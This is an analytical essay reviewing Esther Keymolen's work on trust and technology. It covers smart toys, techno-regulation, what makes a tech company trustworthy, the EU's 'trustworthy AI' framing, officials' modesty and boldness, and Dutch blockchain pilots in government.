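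*Toy story or children story?* (Fosch-Villaronga, van der Hof and colleagues, 2021) applies hybrid ownership to connected toys in general and repeats the concerns about secrecy and gender stereotypes. Van der Hof worked on both papers, so this is not independent support. The later paper is still a useful check because it cites a study by Nash and colleagues of media coverage of incidents with smart toys. Most of the coverage was about privacy, and Nash and colleagues found no reports of direct harm from the content, contacts or conduct they looked for.

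Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues noted that the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which became law in 2024, set requirements according to risk and did not focus specifically on children.

In June 2025, Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI and promised AI-powered products later that year. It then told the news site Axios that it would not announce any such product in 2025, MediaPost (2025) reported. The children's advocacy group Fairplay, quoted by Common Dreams, says that AI toys invade family privacy and disrupt children's relationships. A toy that runs on a large language model could talk about almost anything unless its makers restrict it, so parents would lose the predictability that made Hello Barbie easier to trust.

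### Control or trust?

The makers of Cayla's app blocked the word "atheism", which made it impossible, rather than forbidden, for children to discuss atheism with the doll. This is techno-regulation, in which someone builds a rule into a device or system so that users can't break it. Designers can also build in incentives that encourage behaviour they want. The idea goes back to the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who pointed out that prices, social norms and "architecture" steer people's behaviour, as laws do. Lessig counted software as architecture, along with walls and doors.

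In *Regulating security on the Internet*, Van den Berg and Keymolen (2017) ask whether governments need more control over the internet to make it more secure. They base their answer on the research literature and a few company examples, and don't measure how well either strategy works.

Van den Berg and Keymolen can see why governments like techno-regulation. If a website refuses short passwords, almost everyone complies and nobody has to pay inspectors. But users often don't realise that someone is regulating them, and then they can't object or appeal. Under the rule of law, citizens should know which rules they live under and be able to hold the government to account for them. They also think that techno-regulation restricts the wrong people. Ordinary users stay within the limits, while criminals and spies, who pose the greater danger, look for ways round them.

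Their alternative is to make more use of trust. Security already depends on it, because organisations trust their staff to follow procedures and rely on systems that few people fully understand. Some go further and ask outsiders for help. Google offered between $100 and $20,000 to people who reported weaknesses in its products, and Facebook had a similar programme. Airbnb lets users flag anything suspicious and investigates each case. These companies depend on people they don't control, but they find problems they would otherwise miss or have to spend far more to discover.

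A defender of control could reply that ordinary users' mistakes and deliberate attacks are connected. Attackers often get in through a weak password or outdated software, so a system that prevents those mistakes also makes attacks harder. Van den Berg and Keymolen concede much of this. Early in the article they call techno-regulation "very effective in raising security levels", which is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion that it probably has very little effect. They also accept that trust shouldn't be the dominant strategy in a nuclear plant, where security badges, biometric checks and strict protocols work better. The same reasoning could apply to online banking, or to much of the internet if it is critical infrastructure, as some people they mention believe.

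Their examples don't really show trust replacing control either. Facebook investigates a report before paying for it, and the purpose of finding a weakness is to repair the software. Airbnb also has technical security measures. A designer can avoid secrecy by telling users about a rule, as a website does when it rejects a password. The secrecy objection is much stronger against Cayla's blocked words, which parents could hardly have discovered by looking at the doll.

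This leaves a more modest claim that seems right: control never covers everything and costs users some freedom, so governments shouldn't treat it as the only answer. Tilburg University's entry for *Regulating security on the internet* lists 27 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime includes the article among its university teaching resources on cybercrime. Relying on outsiders is sensible only if they are trustworthy, but Van den Berg and Keymolen address trustworthiness only in a footnote, where they say it falls outside the article's scope.

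## What does Keymolen ask of technology companies, governments and regulators?

Keymolen took up the subject of that footnote six years later, in *Trustworthy tech companies* (2023). By then, scandals had damaged the industry's reputation. The best known involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Companies and regulators agreed that something had to change, but Keymolen thought it was still unclear what people may morally expect of a technology company. As long as that stays unclear, a company can say it cares about its users without having to do much for them.

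On the standard philosophical view, a trustworthy person lets others know what they can count on, is competent in the matter at hand and is willing to use that competence for the people who depend on it. Philosophers developed this view for relations between two people, but a company is a mixture of staff, software and management. Keymolen keeps the three conditions, which she calls assurances, competence and commitment, and asks what each would require of a company.

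### What a company would have to do

Much of the advice about trusting wisely is for the trustor, who has to judge who is trustworthy. Keymolen wants the trustee to do some of this work. She borrows the idea of "rich trustworthiness" from the philosopher Karen Jones. Richly trustworthy people make clear what others can rely on them for and where their competence ends. They can do this by making promises, or by first showing that they can do the job. But app users never meet anyone from the company, and few will look up what its executives have promised, so Keymolen thinks the app itself has to provide these assurances.

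Designers mostly make apps pleasant and efficient, which leads people to trust them whether or not the company is leaking their data. Explanations of AI systems don't help much, because engineers tend to give them to other engineers who want to improve the system, or companies give them only after the system has made a decision. Keymolen wants users to get an explanation beforehand, preferably in a conversation with the application. It would cover what the system was built for, which data it was tested on, how closely those data match the user's situation and what it shouldn't be used for. It would also tell users where their interests conflict with the company's, and whose come first.

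Such honesty can make a product more annoying. Keymolen's example is the warning signal that she and Van der Hof had suggested for smart dolls. The signal would interrupt the game, but parents who don't notice that the doll has changed can't reconsider whether to trust it.

Companies would write these assurances themselves, which is a problem because a company that manipulates its users is unlikely to tell them so, and users can't easily tell a false statement of limits from a true one. Keymolen would reply that a company must meet all three conditions to be trustworthy, so one with poor motives isn't, however good its labels are. That defines trustworthiness, but users would still have only the label to judge by.

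Competence, in this account, requires employees to have techno-moral competences as well as the ability to make things that work. Keymolen takes this idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Techno-moral competences include humility, solidarity, moral imagination and a readiness to speak truth to power, and people develop them through practice. People use them together with practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right in a new situation that no general rule covers.

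Data scientists face a particular obstacle because they mostly see people as entries in a dataset. If an agency has more data on poor households than on rich ones, its fraud detection system will find its suspects among the poor, and the developers may never notice whom it misses. Keymolen draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought the ego keeps people from seeing others justly. Even people who sincerely want to help tend to describe a problem so that they seem the right ones to solve it.

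Keymolen wants students to learn a fairer way of looking during their technical training, when they still know that they have a lot to learn. She suggests inviting a privacy lawyer, an artist or a psychologist into the classroom, who might show that a supposed data problem needs a different solution. She also wants more diverse teams. She presents with sympathy a more radical approach, in which designers use their skills on projects that a community has chosen for itself.

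It is hard to object to any of this, but also hard to see how an outsider would check it. A regulator that requires a course in ethics still can't require humility. Training also won't change much if employees aren't free to act on it. Keymolen cites research in which AI practitioners accepted some responsibility for the effects of their work, but said that powerful employers and governments left them little room to act.

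### Can a company be committed?

Jones holds that someone counting on you should itself be a compelling reason to come through. People who behave well only to protect their reputation or avoid a fine may stop when those incentives disappear. Keymolen agrees, but thinks this may not hold for companies. A global company is too far from its customers for their dependence to motivate it. It can tailor a service to each of them without knowing what is at stake in their lives, and it answers first to its shareholders. Being trustworthy becomes difficult when shareholders and customers want different things.

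Keymolen therefore gives the law a larger role than Jones's view of individuals suggests. Rules such as the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act reduce conflicts of interest and make companies answer for what they do. Jones also accepts that removing competing considerations can make an almost trustworthy person trustworthy.

A company can obey the law and still treat people badly. It can collect consent without protecting the data properly, or publish a legally complete privacy policy that its users would consider unfair. A committed company would go further, for example by writing readable terms and conditions.

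Many companies have also adopted voluntary codes and ethical principles. Keymolen says these can count as internal motivation, the company's version of caring that someone relies on it, but she is wary of them. Of more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines that one study collected, only ten had proper means of enforcement. She suspects that many companies see ethics mainly as marketing. If so, their motive is external and will fade when the commercial advantage does. She proposes backing up the promises with reporting duties, audits, certification and sometimes the law. In 2022, for instance, the Dutch House of Representatives endorsed making a human rights assessment of algorithms mandatory.

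This remedy creates a dilemma, because following a compulsory ethics scheme no longer shows inner commitment, while outsiders can't easily tell a voluntary one from advertising. A 1996 argument by Jones, which Bareis recounts in *The trustification of AI*, makes the dilemma worse. Jones wrote that an old car can be reliable but not trustworthy, because people can trust only things that have a will. A company that behaves well only because of fines seems to be reliable in the same way, without being trustworthy.

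Perhaps the best way to judge a company's commitment is to look at how it is organised. A company shows commitment that advertising can't imitate if it gives an outside auditor the right to publish bad findings and can't revoke that right. Keymolen suggests something similar when she demands that companies anchor ethics in their structure and business model, though she doesn't say how much anchoring is enough. The most telling evidence would be what a company does when its principles cost it money. Researchers could study that, but Keymolen acknowledges that her account had not yet been tested empirically. She guesses that few companies would meet its standards.

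### "Trustworthy AI" as a slogan

Keymolen supports her broad view of competence by citing the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. According to the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Other scholars have viewed the guidelines less favourably.

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word open enough for people who disagree to unite behind it. "Sustainability", for example, appeals both to investors in energy-saving technology and to activists who want people to use less energy altogether. They see some use in the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it brings lawyers, ethicists and industry into one regulatory project. But when they read the guidelines closely, they find that industry's demands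 dominate, which leaves ethicists to choose between approving what industry wants and openly fighting it.

Bareis objects that the EU's rules never define trust, so the reasoning becomes circular, with AI considered trustworthy because it has gone through the EU's procedures. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system or a third party assesses whether it conforms to the rules, and Bareis questions whether profit-seeking companies will assess themselves strictly. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages, beginning with bans on certain uses in February 2025. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (2025) adds that the Commission's mostly technical and legal measures are too limited to deal with the social side of generative AI.

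Bareis's charge of circularity doesn't apply to Keymolen, because she defines trust and trustworthiness before asking who meets the standard. She also asks whether companies, rather than software, are trustworthy, so she can leave open whether an algorithm could ever deserve trust. Stamboliev and Christiaens's criticism is a bigger problem for her, because she assumes that law and good intentions can bring a company's business largely into line with its users' interests. If a company makes money by keeping people on an app longer than they would like, clearer terms won't remove the conflict, and someone has to decide whether that business is acceptable. Keymolen says more about such political decisions when she writes about government.

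### Modesty and boldness in government

Karen Yeung, a scholar of law and technology, coined the term "New Public Analytics" for government that uses data analysis to inform or even automate official decisions. She traces it to technical advances and to social, economic and political pressures, above all the commercial success of data analysis in the private sector. In *New Public Analytics*, a reply published in the *Tilburg Law Review* that April, Keymolen (2023) adds a human cause. Following Plessner, she argues that humans have always used tools to make an uncertain life bearable, so an algorithm that seems able to predict the future attracts officials even when nobody is trying to sell it to them.

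Keymolen warns that technology also changes the aims it is meant to serve. Energy-saving appliances don't necessarily get people to consume less, and consumption may be the real problem. A charging point for electric cars can serve whoever arrives first or give priority to premium subscribers, and whoever programs it has to choose. In one city, residents could use an app to report damaged roads. Neighbourhoods with fewer smartphone users sent in fewer reports, and their roads fell behind on maintenance.

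Yeung wants lawyers to find ways of holding such systems to account. Keymolen agrees but doesn't think laws will be enough, because officials can still choose between meeting the formal requirements and trying to achieve the law's purpose. She asks officials for two virtues that seem hard to combine, modesty and boldness, and calls this "paradoxical leadership". Modest officials remember that data show only part of reality, that technology will surprise them and that some problems need a different kind of solution. Bold officials get involved while a system is still in development and insist that parliament, ministries and regulators help decide how it works, instead of leaving this to the supplier.

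The two virtues are more compatible than the label suggests, because an official who knows that a system may go wrong has every reason to step in early. The more serious problem is that a modest official who doubts an algorithm's output may have no authority to overrule it, and a bold one may lose their job. Keymolen recognises this. She writes that officials need to know what happens inside a system before they can exercise these virtues, and that the law should provide for transparency, public consultation and the protection of whistleblowers. The virtues were meant to supplement the law, but they therefore also depend on it. She presents the idea as a first sketch, and it doesn't yet include guidance on when an official should stop doubting and act.

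### Inside a blockchain project

From June 2020 to December 2024, Keymolen and Goossens led CHAIN, a blockchain project that let her see how officials deal with a new technology in practice. According to Tilburg University's *Blockchain in the network society*, the researchers asked which values conflict when public bodies exercise authority through blockchain networks, and what the rule of law then requires.

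The researchers had trouble finding blockchain projects to study. Enthusiasts had announced many uses for the technology, but when the researchers contacted the people involved, they repeatedly found that a project had stopped or had never been more than an idea. *After the announcement* (Meyers, Van Oirsouw and colleagues, 2023), which Keymolen and Goossens co-wrote, follows a project that was still going, an app called the Red Button. People who couldn't pay their debts would press a button in the app to tell the CJIB, the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, that they were seeking help from their municipality, and the agency would pause collection. Eindhoven and The Hague took part, and the partners ran a pilot in autumn 2021. The researchers observed more than 50 online meetings and held 30 interviews.

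People on the project often said there would be "no personal data on the blockchain". A law firm had examined the plan early on, using a protocol from the technology supplier, and found the claim correct in concept. The partners came to treat this advice as a data protection impact assessment, the formal study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires for some projects, although the firm said it had not done one. When the researchers asked where the personal data would be instead, they often heard that this was a technical matter for later. The partners gave similar answers about freedom of information and administrative law.

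CHAIN's other case was the Energy Wallet, which the municipality of Emmen planned to use to distribute energy subsidies. It too was meant to keep personal data off the blockchain. But as Goossens explains in North Sea Region's *Interview #16 Jurgen Goossens*, a Dutch public body that grants or refuses a subsidy has to tell the applicant how to appeal, and it can hardly do so without knowing who applied. A design that was excellent for privacy could therefore weaken citizens' legal protection.

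He also mentions a conflict of values in the Red Button. The designers wanted to give people control over their data, but someone in a debt crisis mainly wants help and some peace.

The app would also change who decides. CJIB officials could grant or refuse a pause as they saw fit, but in the original design everyone who pressed the button would get one. Meyers and colleagues describe this as a shift of discretion from civil servants to the system. They are right to point this out, though it isn't necessarily a loss, as many debtors would prefer a guaranteed pause to an official's judgement. The shift is more worrying for people in situations the designers didn't foresee. Most people with serious debts also have several creditors, and the CJIB's policy doesn't bind the others.

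Meyers and Keymolen (2023) argue in *Realizing a blockchain solution without blockchain?* that blockchain applications require new relations of trust, because organisations have to find new ways of collaborating to make them work. They disagree with enthusiasts who call blockchain "trustless" because its users supposedly don't need to rely on a bank, a government or each other. They also argue that blockchain can influence a project that ends up not using it, because stories about control, privacy and efficiency have already steered people's choices. The two Dutch projects show how a reassuring phrase can keep people from asking further questions, which is a good practical argument for modesty. However, two projects are too few to establish how common these problems are, and the Red Button was still unfinished when the researchers wrote about it.

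The collaboration has since extended its work to AI. In *Public Governance and Emerging Technologies*, an open-access book they edited in 2025, Goossens, Keymolen and Stanojević want public bodies to put the citizen's perspective first when they use or regulate new technology. In the opening chapter, *Governance by technology, governance of technology* (Stanojević, Goossens and Keymolen, 2025), they argue that public values and trust should lead the development of legislation.

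### Rules for a fictional person

Keymolen had already made the citizen's perspective central to her inaugural address of 19 April 2024. According to Tilburg University's advance summary, *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*, she argues that regulators think about people, but not about people as they really are. She discusses four figures: the citizen, the technology professional, the civil servant and the scientist.

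Regulation assumes that citizens control their own data, but Keymolen calls such a citizen a fiction. People accept cookies without knowing what they are agreeing to. Sometimes they want something that isn't on offer, such as deciding about privacy as a group, or would rather not know that they may have inherited a disease.

Technology professionals, civil servants and scientists struggle with tasks they can't complete alone. Technology professionals have to build systems that are fair and respect human dignity, and increasingly they treat this as a technical question they can answer with code. Civil servants work hard to check whether algorithms discriminate, but that doesn't help a person who fits none of the system's categories. Scientists can describe what might happen under different policies, but some choices belong to democratic politics. Keymolen relies less on professionals' good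 judgement here than in her article on companies.

Citizens who click "accept" on a cookie notice without reading it are also a problem for that article, because they may ignore an app's explanation of its limits too. A doll's warning may work the first time but only irritate people after that.

Keymolen returns to Plessner's idea that humans keep shaping their lives, often with technology, and never finish. She doesn't conclude that people are deficient and need correcting, and she thinks regulation should protect their changeability. According to the summary, "only when we cherish the unpredictability of humans will technology truly serve us". Since no technology will ever fit people perfectly, she asks for solutions when things go wrong, alternatives, checks and balances, and exit strategies.

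In the CHAIN cases, this could mean letting a debtor who can't use the Red Button call a counsellor, giving subsidy applicants a way to appeal, and making sure a public body can abandon a failing system without stopping the service.

Keymolen's criticism that the law relies on a fiction is convincing for rules based on consent, but less so for data law as a whole. The GDPR also requires companies to keep data secure and to collect no more than they need, whatever a user has clicked. The AI Act places most of its duties on those who supply or deploy AI systems. Such rules already allow for people who don't read the small print. Her call for non-digital alternatives goes further than either law, and it would be expensive. Public bodies often automate to save money, and they would lose part of that saving if they kept staff available for people who can't or won't use the app.
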